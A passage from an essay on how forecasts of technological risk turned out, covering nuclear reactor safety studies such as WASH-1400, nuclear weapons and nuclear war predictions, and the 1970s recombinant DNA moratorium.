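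The NRC later asked seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz et al., 1978) concluded that the method was sound but that the study had "greatly understated" its error bounds. The reviewers could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low. The study team had given operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, which pushed the figure up. On the other hand, the team had treated common-cause failures inadequately, and the reviewers did not accept that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. They also said that some of the statistics were wrong and that outsiders could barely follow the calculations.

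Harold Lewis, the physicist who chaired the review, repeated in "Nuclear Reactors", an episode of the television programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen had understated the risk itself. Newspapers were less careful. When the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, the *Washington Post* reported that the regulator had called the study unreliable.

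### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying cooling water to a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The backup pumps did not work because of a maintenance error. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but it stuck open and water escaped from the reactor. The control panel wrongly indicated that the valve had closed. The operators turned off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity got out.

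Rasmussen's team had got the type of accident right but had not described this sequence. They had analysed a reactor from a different manufacturer, and they had no branch in which operators shut down the pumps because they had misread an instrument. Engineers had traditionally designed reactors to survive the worst accident they considered credible, the sudden rupture of a large pipe, and assumed that the plant would then cope with anything smaller. The team found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than large ones. A large break lowers the pressure, so high-volume pumps can flood the core, but after a small break the pressure stays high and the plant depends on different pumps and on operators who understand what is happening.

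The team had also found that human error and *transients* (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down, such as a loss of outside power) mattered more than engineers had thought. Six months before the accident, Lewis and his colleagues complained that the NRC was neglecting all three findings. After the accident, an official inquiry led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin pointed out that four years earlier the study had identified accidents like this one as leading contributors to core damage, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006).

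This is the best evidence in the model's favour. The team had to consider every route to a core melt and compare their probabilities, so mundane accidents got as much attention as the spectacular one. The study also found that a valve problem was the largest contributor to core melt in one of the two reactors. That finding led operators to fix the problem at the affected reactors by 1978, which made the accident the study had forecast less likely.

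The accident is weaker evidence about the frequency of melts. Large American reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years by 1978. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt in that time was 1.5%, and at 1 in 4,000 it was 7%. Three Mile Island therefore suggested that the central figure of 1 in 20,000 was too low, but a single accident could also have been bad luck.

### Perrow's argument

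The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic lesson from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them, because of two properties. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts of the system affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to work out what has gone wrong. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody expected and spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they were built into the system, not because they were frequent.

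Perrow did not think more safety equipment would solve the problem, since every added device can interact with the others. He did not think better management would either. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise when something strange happens, but a tightly coupled system requires them to follow procedures exactly and immediately, and no organisation can fully do both. He put nuclear plants among the most complex and tightly coupled technologies, and recommended abandoning them.

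If this forecast was right, event trees would miss the accidents that matter, because those come from combinations nobody has thought of, and better data on pumps and valves wouldn't help. Lewis and his colleagues agreed that no event tree can be complete, but they thought analysts could show with reasonable assurance that the omissions were small. Later discoveries give some support to each side. WASH-1400 had not examined the risk while a reactor was shut down, which a French study in 1990 found could be comparable to the risk at full power. Analysts also found new ways for pump seals to fail and new ways for operators to recover. When the NRC redid the analysis for five plants in 1990, its core damage figures were still between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so these omissions had not made the original estimate badly wrong.

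Perrow gave no accident rate and no scale for measuring complexity or coupling. He came closest to giving a date in the title of his chapter on nuclear power, where he predicted more Three Mile Islands "soon". Chernobyl followed two years after the book, so he was right about the world as a whole, but he was wrong about the United States, whose reactors he mostly wrote about, since no American power reactor has had a core-damage accident since 1979. His supporters can reply that the theory never specified a number of years, but then hardly any period without accidents could count against it.

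Chernobyl fits Perrow's theory fairly well. During a test, operators put the reactor into an unstable state that they did not understand, and their attempt to shut it down made the power surge within seconds. But the designers had known about some of the reactor's dangerous properties and had not told the operators enough about them. A country with a better reactor and more open officials might have avoided the accident while still facing Perrow's dilemma.

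Fukushima fits Perrow's account less well. The tsunami cut off the power that the cooling systems needed, and three cores melted. Once the power was gone, events moved too fast for the operators, as Perrow would have expected. But the accident began when a single outside event disabled many backups together, a common-cause failure of the kind that PRA analysts had worried about since the 1970s. WASH-1400 had identified a total loss of electrical power as an important route to core damage, and later PRAs had shown that floods could matter too. In 2008, the plant's owner had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above what the plant could withstand.

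Other critics made narrower objections that are easier to check. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, accused PRA analysts of assuming that plants always met safety rules, although inspectors reported more than a thousand violations a year. It also said that they ignored ageing, underestimated workers' mistakes and assumed that the steel vessel around the core could not fail. The last point was nearly true of WASH-1400, whose team considered vessel failure but judged it too unlikely to add to the risk. Engineers can correct a wrong assumption of this kind and recalculate the risk, but they cannot do this with an objection such as "tight coupling".

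### Counting the accidents

By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight reactors whose cores had melted significantly by then: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima. That is about one reactor for every 1,900 reactor-years.

If a forecast rate times this exposure gives an expected $m$ accidents, and the accidents are independent, the chance of exactly $k$ is

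$$\frac{m^k e^{-m}}{k!}.$$

The three melts at Fukushima had one cause, so they were not independent. Raju says it is incorrect to count them as one, and he is right for an average rate, because each of the three reactors adds to the operating years. But it is safer to treat them as one event when judging how surprising the record is. The last column of the table does this, which leaves six events.

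| Source of the rate | Core damage per reactor-year | Expected accidents (actual: 8) | Chance of six or more events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' PRAs for three newer designs | 1 to 7 in 10 million | 0.002 to 0.01 | Practically zero |
| WASH-1400, central figure | 1 in 20,000 | 0.76 | 1 in 7,000 |
| WASH-1400, five times higher | 1 in 4,000 | 3.8 | 19% |
| US accident record | 3 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 31% |

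WASH-1400's central estimate was therefore much too low as a forecast for all the world's reactors. The top of its stated range was much closer, which supports Lewis's complaint that the team overstated its certainty.

Rasmussen's team, however, had studied only American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. The two reactors at Saint-Laurent were gas-cooled, and one of the accidents there melted only 50 kilograms of fuel. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no Western country would have licensed. Without these, there are three separate accidents, at five light-water reactors. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents is at most 4%, which still counts against the study but is much higher than 1 in 7,000. The United States alone has had one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, against an expected 0.19. The chance of at least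 one was 17%, so the American record does not refute the study. That record would also be unsurprising if the true American rate were as high as Raju's world average.

Some defenders of WASH-1400 thought it was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* estimated that the central figure was most likely 12 times too high, which would make the true rate about 1 in 240,000. At that rate, even the single American accident would have had less than a 2% chance of happening by now. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (*Nuclear Technology*, 1981) used data on light-water reactors worldwide and concluded that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate. The accidents at Greifswald and Fukushima have made that conclusion very hard to defend.

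Raju's own target was the first row of the table, the makers' figures for reactors on offer to India. Starting from the assumption that every accident rate was equally plausible, he used the record to calculate the probability that the true rate was as low as the makers claimed. The answers ranged from about 1 in 10¹⁷ down to 1 in 10³¹, depending on the design and on how he counted Fukushima. (He dates Three Mile Island two years too early, but this is far too small a slip to matter.)

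These enormous numbers rule out accident rates below 1 in a million for past reactors, but the makers had claimed those rates for new designs. Raju anticipated this objection and reran the calculation with safety improving over time. The probabilities were still tiny, but he had assumed that safety could have improved by at most a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors. The makers' figures are hundreds or thousands of times lower than the historical average, so the assumption itself largely ruled them out. The accident record is good evidence that PRAs have been overconfident, which is a reason to distrust the new figures, but it can't test them directly because the new reactors have barely run.

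### The regulator's reply

After Fukushima, critics complained that probabilistic risk assessments gave much lower accident rates than those observed, and that they had failed to predict what happened there. NRC commissioner George Apostolakis set up a team to answer the critics. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) makes three main points.

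They argue first that reactors are not interchangeable. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats plants in Japan, Ukraine and Nebraska as identical, but even among American plants, PRA estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Published rates from the world record also depend on what people count. Those Siu and colleagues collected run from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, based on between three and eleven accidents. Second, they say reactors have changed, partly in response to past accidents and partly to PRAs. Both points are fair, and Rasmussen's team had warned against applying its figure to the reactors of the year 2000.

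The third point is more doubtful. Siu and colleagues state that PRAs "do not make predictions". They say a PRA describes current knowledge, much as a probability model of two dice makes seven the most likely total without predicting that the next roll will be seven. An accident that the PRA rated unlikely would therefore not show that the PRA was wrong.

The comparison with dice undermines their argument, because a few hundred rolls would soon expose a loaded pair even though one roll can't refute the model. A core damage frequency is a forecast in the same sense, and the NRC's staff use it as one. They use the average for American plants, about 1 in 20,000, to calculate a 0.5% chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the country each year, or 5% over ten years. They add that this forecast is conditional on the plants not changing.

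It can also be tested, though it is much easier to refute than to confirm. At a 5% chance per decade, two separate accidents within ten years would have a probability of about 1 in 800, and most people would then reject the figure. Confirming it would take about 600 years without an accident. The condition makes testing harder still, because engineers change the plants after every accident, and the NRC can then call the old figure out of date. To prevent that, the NRC would have to fix the estimates for the whole fleet in advance and compare them with what happened. American plants produced such estimates in the mid-1990s, and together they implied about a 1% chance of an accident per year. Thirty years without an accident is to be expected at that rate, but also at a rate several times lower.

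Parts of a PRA are much easier to test than its overall risk estimate. Pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to count the failures, and when the NRC checked the failure rates used in PRAs against operating data, they mostly agreed. Some early expert estimates of how often initiating events occur were too high. So the critics who blamed the inputs were at least partly wrong. These checks can't show whether the list of accidents is complete, or whether the analysts have found all the causes that could disable several systems together. Three Mile Island and Fukushima exposed these weaknesses. The NRC keeps a systematic record of near misses, as NASA could have done with its O-rings, and near misses give some evidence on both questions.

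Siu and colleagues concede that a large gap between PRAs and the accident record should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. They also acknowledge that the published error ranges usually cover uncertainty about the inputs but not model error. Lewis's group made much the same criticism of WASH-1400 in 1978.

### Very low figures for new reactors

Since 2012 the world's reactors have run for more than 5,000 reactor-years without another core-damage accident. The chance of this would have been 7% at Raju's average rate and 78% at a rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years. The record gives some support to the regulator's claim that reactors have become safer, but a single accident could overturn that evidence, as Fukushima did after the accident-free years that followed Greifswald.

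PRA estimates are now far too low to check against experience. Siu and colleagues report estimates for new designs between 4 in 100 million and 2 in a million per reactor-year. In its 1990 study of five plants, the NRC had advised caution about any core damage estimate below 1 in 100,000 because analysts might have left out some events. All the new estimates are below that level. Westinghouse puts the rate for its AP1000 reactor at about 5 in 10 million. Showing from operation alone that the rate is no higher would take about six million reactor-years without an accident, or 15,000 years for a fleet of 400 AP1000s.

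## How did forecasts about nuclear weapons and nuclear war turn out?

Forecasts about nuclear weapons covered more kinds of questions than forecasts about reactors. Physicists tried to work out whether a bomb was possible and how big an explosion would be, and they soon found out. Scientists, politicians and writers tried to predict who would build bombs and whether anyone would use them again. They were right that the United States would soon lose its monopoly, but some expected far more nuclear states than there are now, or a nuclear disaster by a date that passed long ago without one. More moderate estimates of the risk of nuclear war remain almost untested.

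### Was a bomb possible?

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method physicists were then using, which was to split nuclei by firing protons at them. A hit released more energy than the proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed.

The physicist Leo Szilard was in London when he read about the speech, and he soon thought of another method. Nuclei don't repel neutrons, because neutrons have no electric charge. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, two neutrons would become four, then eight, releasing more energy at each step. This verbal argument was conditional, because Szilard didn't know whether such an element existed. He suspected beryllium, which doesn't work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium five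 years later, and other teams soon found that it gave off the extra neutrons.

Rutherford's argument was also verbal. He wrongly generalized from the one method he knew to all possible methods. A reactor analyst can make a similar mistake by leaving a branch off an event tree.

The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky both use this story to argue that people shouldn't rely heavily on an eminent scientist's dismissal of a technology. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, thinks it is weaker evidence than they suggest. Szilard looked for a method partly because the speech had annoyed him, so the timing was not just bad luck for Rutherford. Historians also dispute how quickly Szilard had the idea and how much of it he had worked out. Rutherford may even have seen the danger and hidden it on purpose. One reader replied to Aird that a dismissal that provokes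 its own refutation shows how unpredictable technology is. The reader's argument was stronger on that point, and Aird partly conceded it. If Rutherford meant what he said, his confident forecast was wrong.

Aird has stronger doubts about a second story. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility", and less than four years later Fermi was running the first reactor. But when colleagues asked what he meant by "remote", he said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that this "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". As Aird points out, events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this case can't show that Fermi's judgement was poor. He did choose his words badly, because most people would take "remote" to mean much less than 10%.

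*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. In 1961 the American military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took that to mean the odds were good.

### Would a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During World War II, Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, raised the possibility that its heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse in a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who showed that this could not happen. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the first nuclear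 test, Trinity, so their report may differ somewhat from the wartime version.

For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air has to gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The main loss comes from X-rays given off by hot electrons. Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains that air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. The three physicists calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". The reaction dies out if this ratio stays above 1.

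Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately used worst-case assumptions, such as that nuclei would fuse whenever they came close enough to touch. Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and it fell that low only at around 100 billion degrees. Heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature would have required the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of material. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

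The forecast that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere has proved correct, even for bombs thousands of times more powerful than Trinity. The physicists had still mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work.

Arthur Compton, who ran the wartime plutonium project, reportedly told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how anyone had calculated this, because the 1946 report contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. He asked Bethe, who replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

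Compton's number was therefore a subjective probability that looked like the output of a model, much like NASA's 1 in 100,000. Bethe may have been right about the physics, but the chance that the physicists had made an unnoticed mistake could easily have been greater than three in a million.

Fermi took bets before the Trinity test on whether it would destroy the world. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), this was a joke, and General Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, decided afterwards that it had calmed people's nerves.

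### The lithium that was supposed to do nothing

American weapons scientists made a much worse forecast nine years later. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected an explosion of about 5 or 6 megatons and got 15.

The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers counted on this reaction and assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 as well, producing tritium and another neutron. This was a model error, because the model left out that reaction and more precise figures for the reactions it included would not have helped.

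Fallout sickened people on inhabited atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. One crew member died. According to a mailing-list post by Clark (2001), Bernard O'Keefe, who attended most of the American tests, said that experienced observers 50 miles away thought for a few seconds that the atmosphere had caught fire.

Both calculations depended on nuclear reactions that nobody had fully measured. The atmosphere team only needed to show that the energy gained stayed below the energy lost, so it could set every uncertain quantity to overstate the danger. The Bravo designers wanted a best estimate, and leaving something out could make that estimate too low. For safety planning, they could have calculated the size of the explosion if all the lithium reacted.

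### The arms race

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, including Leo Szilard, wrote a secret memorandum that became known as the Franck Report, after their chairman, James Franck. It urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The scientists forecast that, without an international agreement, an arms race would start as soon as the United States revealed the bomb. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

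In the Franck Report of June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists predicted a nuclear arms race unless countries agreed on international control. They used no model. They argued that scientists everywhere already knew the basic physics and that other countries could find uranium, so secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years. Negotiations on international control failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviets to take as long as 20 years, and even in the summer of 1949 the CIA thought 1953 the most likely date.

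The Franck Report correctly predicted a nuclear arms race. Its date for the first Soviet bomb was very accurate, though partly by luck. Soviet spies had stolen the American plutonium design, and without it the first Soviet test would probably have come a year or two later. Its date for Soviet parity with the United States was too early, at least in numbers of weapons. In 1955 the United States still had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

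Later warnings were less accurate. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Even counting Israel, which has never admitted having the bomb, there were about six in 1970, seven in 1975 and nine by 2023.

Kennedy had qualified his warning with "unless we are successful", referring to the test ban negotiations. The great powers signed a partial ban in August 1963, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. His warning may have helped prevent the spread it predicted. American pressure stopped weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. But many countries that could have built a bomb never seriously tried, so Kennedy probably also overestimated how many would want one.

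In December 1960 C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a physicist, told American scientists that if the arms race continued and more countries joined it, some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most, through accident, folly or madness. He called this a certainty. Both conditions were met: China got the bomb in 1964, and the world's stockpile nearly doubled over the decade. No nuclear explosion resulted from accident, folly or madness in that time, though American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain and Greenland, and the conventional explosives in some of the bombs blew up.

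Snow appealed to statistics. He was right that a small annual risk becomes a near-certainty if it lasts long enough, but he had no good reason for saying ten years. If the years are independent, a risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century but less than 10% over a decade. For an explosion within ten years to be 99% certain, the annual risk would have to be 37%.

### Forecasts collected in advance

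Famous warnings are a poor sample of past forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided that problem by collecting forecasts in 1988 and 1997 and waiting to see how they turned out. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power, supported by at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group were specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread, and the others were well-educated generalists. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions, and nine of them were specialists in that subject.

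The researchers compared these subjective probabilities with two very simple models. One always forecast no change. The other gave every case the true base rate, which nobody could have known beforehand. These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better:

| | Specialists | Generalists | True base rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
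| Border changes and secessions | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons had half the error of forecasts from a model that had been given the actual average outcome, but expertise made no difference to the accuracy of forecasts about borders.

A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* by the same researchers, gives the average 25-year forecasts for individual countries:

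| Country | Specialists | Generalists | First declared test after the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | 1998 |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | 2006 |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | 1998 |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | None |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | None |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | None |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | None |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | None |

The specialists gave higher probabilities than the generalists to the three countries that went on to test and lower ones to most of those that didn't, so they were not simply more alarmed. When the specialists gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

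One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, that North Korea was five to ten years from having a nuclear weapon, and that Israel and the United States would make it hard for countries in the Middle East to get one. India and Pakistan tested bombs in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. This was a very good verbal argument, but the researchers who selected it already knew the results.

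The evidence for the specialists' advantage is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only three countries that became declared nuclear powers. The researchers calculated that the advantage was very unlikely to be due to chance, but they treated 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases. Those cases overlap, because the same countries appear repeatedly and a nuclear test within ten years is also a test within 25. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so the results provide little evidence about faster-moving ones.

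### Why borders were harder

Some of the difference between the two subjects comes from the scoring. Borders changed in 23% of cases over 25 years and nuclear status in 12%, and Brier scores are usually worse for events whose frequency is closer to 50%. But the gap remains on a measure that ignores base rates. In random pairs of one case where the event happened and one where it didn't, the specialists gave the higher probability to the case where it happened 97% of the time for nuclear weapons and about 75% of the time for borders.

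Paul Poast, a political scientist, suggests that nuclear weapons are a technical subject and that outsiders underestimate how hard they are to build (*Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, 2023). That could explain why the specialists beat the generalists, but not why both groups did worse at forecasting border changes. Daniel Treisman, another political scientist, offers an explanation for both results that Tetlock and colleagues find convincing. He argues that every country that builds a bomb needs much the same things, including fissile material, engineers and leaders who want the weapon enough to defy sanctions. Borders change for many different local reasons, so knowing about Sudan doesn't help much in forecasting changes to Ukraine's borders.

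Tetlock's group thinks that the answers to a few questions might reproduce the specialists' forecasts. The questions are whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether allies could reassure it, or sanctions or force could stop it. Adding up the answers would turn a verbal argument into a simple quantitative model. Nobody has yet tested whether that model would forecast as well as the specialists.

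### Why the absence of nuclear war settles so little

The 1997 group also estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would be used in combat in the next 25 years. The specialists' average was 11% and the generalists' was 18%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the specialists scored better, but this is only weak evidence in their favour because both averages implied that 25 years without nuclear use was likely (89% for the specialists and 82% for the generalists). If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the generalists would have scored better.

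The whole period since 1945 doesn't narrow the estimate of annual risk much further. By the rule of three, 81 years without nuclear war rule out annual risks above about 3.7% with 95% confidence, assuming that the risk was the same every year. If the risk were 1% a year, there would still be a 44% chance of going 81 years without nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the annual risk between 1997 and 2022 was 5% and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller.

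Near misses are harder to use as evidence about nuclear war than they were for the Shuttle's O-rings, because people disagree about what counts as one. In Tetlock's 1997 group, those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile remembered many more moments when the Cold War could have turned nuclear, and they also gave higher odds of a future war. Nobody can measure how close the superpowers came to war over Cuba in 1962 in the way that anyone can measure the depth of erosion in an O-ring.

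Recent estimates are much lower than Snow's. In October 2024, Williams and colleagues published the largest survey so far. They asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-range questions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. A sample of the American public said 10%.

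Over 20 years, these figures correspond to annual risks of about 0.26%, 0.05% and 0.5%. The chance of 81 years without such a catastrophe would be 81% at the experts' rate and 96% at the superforecasters', so history doesn't show which group is right. Some parts of the experts' reasoning can be tested much sooner. For example, they gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and said an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe.

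### Nuclear winter

Other forecasts are conditional, describing what would follow a nuclear war. It is easy to give conditional forecasts too much credit. In 1990, for example, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to major wars if the NATO alliance dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so the forecast is untested, yet Poast concludes that it was "actually quite accurate".

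In December 1983 five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a model of nuclear winter, the change in climate that could follow a large nuclear war. In the model, burning cities send up huge amounts of soot. Sunlight heats the soot and lifts it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and the ground below grows dark and cold. In the main case, temperatures in the middle of continents fall to between −15 and −25°C.

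That model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no winds or oceans to carry heat. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which some people called "nuclear autumn". Later models again showed more severe cooling. Alan Robock and colleagues calculated in 2007 that 150 million tonnes of soot would cool the world by 7–8°C on average for several years. The most important dispute now is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere, which is an input to the climate models. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would get there to have much effect on the climate.

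The Kuwait oil fires of 1991 provided a partial test of the nuclear winter forecasts. Before the fires started, Sagan warned that smoke from burning wells might rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer replied that it would stay low and wash out within days. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The sky over the Gulf went black at noon and temperatures there dropped by several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere, and South Asia's harvests were not disrupted. Sagan later admitted he had been wrong.

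A model produced a good forecast on the same question. While the wells were still burning, scientists at Britain's Meteorological Office used it to forecast severe cooling near the fires and hardly any effect on the monsoon or the global climate. They had the advantage of observations of the actual smoke.

The 1991 Kuwait oil fires confirmed that thick smoke cools the ground beneath it. They also showed that smoke doesn't always lift itself into the stratosphere, although hundreds of separate oil wells are a poor model for a burning city. Smoke from forest fires in western Canada in 2017 did lift itself. It started higher, at about 12 kilometres, and heating by sunlight raised it to 23 kilometres within two months.

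The closest historical match is the American bombing of Japan in 1945, which burned large parts of 69 cities. Robock and Brian Zambri searched temperature records for cooling afterwards and found none they could distinguish from natural variation. They estimated that the fires produced too little soot for a clear effect, so even this case doesn't test the forecast for a large nuclear war.

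## Who was right about genetic engineering, laboratory escapes and epidemics?

In the 1970s, biologists halted promising genetic engineering research because of a verbal argument about its risks. They could test part of this argument by experiment, unlike arguments about nuclear war, and tests on mice showed that they had worried too much. Forty years later, scientists on opposite sides of a dispute about influenza research used the same accident records to calculate risks that differed by a factor of about 40 million. Models of real epidemics have been useful a few weeks ahead but much less reliable over longer periods, either because the early data fitted many different outcomes or because people changed their behaviour.

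### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine genes from bacteria with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group was also interested in growing the viral DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg put the experiment off. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack feared the bacteria might give people cancer. He later compared the situation to the time just before Hiroshima, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

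By 1974 cutting and rejoining DNA from different species had become much easier, and several laboratories wanted to try it. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The first would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they didn't already carry. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

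Their argument was entirely verbal. Researchers usually used *E. coli* to copy the new DNA. It lives in people and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so the new DNA might escape and spread widely. This concern rested, in the letter's words, on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

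In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, with some loud dissent, to resume genetic engineering experiments under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its version of the rules in 1976. It banned some experiments and required others to use secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

### Giving mice a cloned virus

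An NIH team that included Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe then tested one of the feared cases. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so easily that even a small amount of working virus would show up in the animals' blood tests. They inserted the virus's complete DNA into *E. coli* and fed the living bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice with polyoma, according to results published in 1979.

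This was because polyoma DNA is a closed loop, which the researchers had to cut open to insert into the bacterial DNA. To make a virus, a mouse cell would have to cut the insert out at exactly the right places and close the loop again. When the team joined two copies end to end, a cell could recover a complete loop more easily, and some injected material caused infections. Critics of the research pointed to that result, but it required an unusual construction and an injection, and even then the DNA was far less infectious than the ordinary virus.

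People would be more likely to swallow escaped DNA than to be injected with it. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that pure viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at infecting mice by injection, though a thousandth of a microgram or less could still infect them. Mice that swallowed micrograms of it, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

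These experiments covered one virus, one kind of bacterium and one host, and did not test toxin genes. But they refuted one step in the argument about tumour viruses. Specialists in gut infections had already weakened another step at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where they agreed that adding pieces of foreign DNA could not turn K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into an epidemic germ. K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and could no longer settle in a healthy gut.

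### Was it a false alarm?

The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of 1978 and continued to do so in the early 1980s. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments in the United States were unregulated, and good high schools taught them. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that scientists had done millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. Both had helped to organise the Asilomar meeting, yet they concluded that the colleagues who had seen no risk at all had been right.

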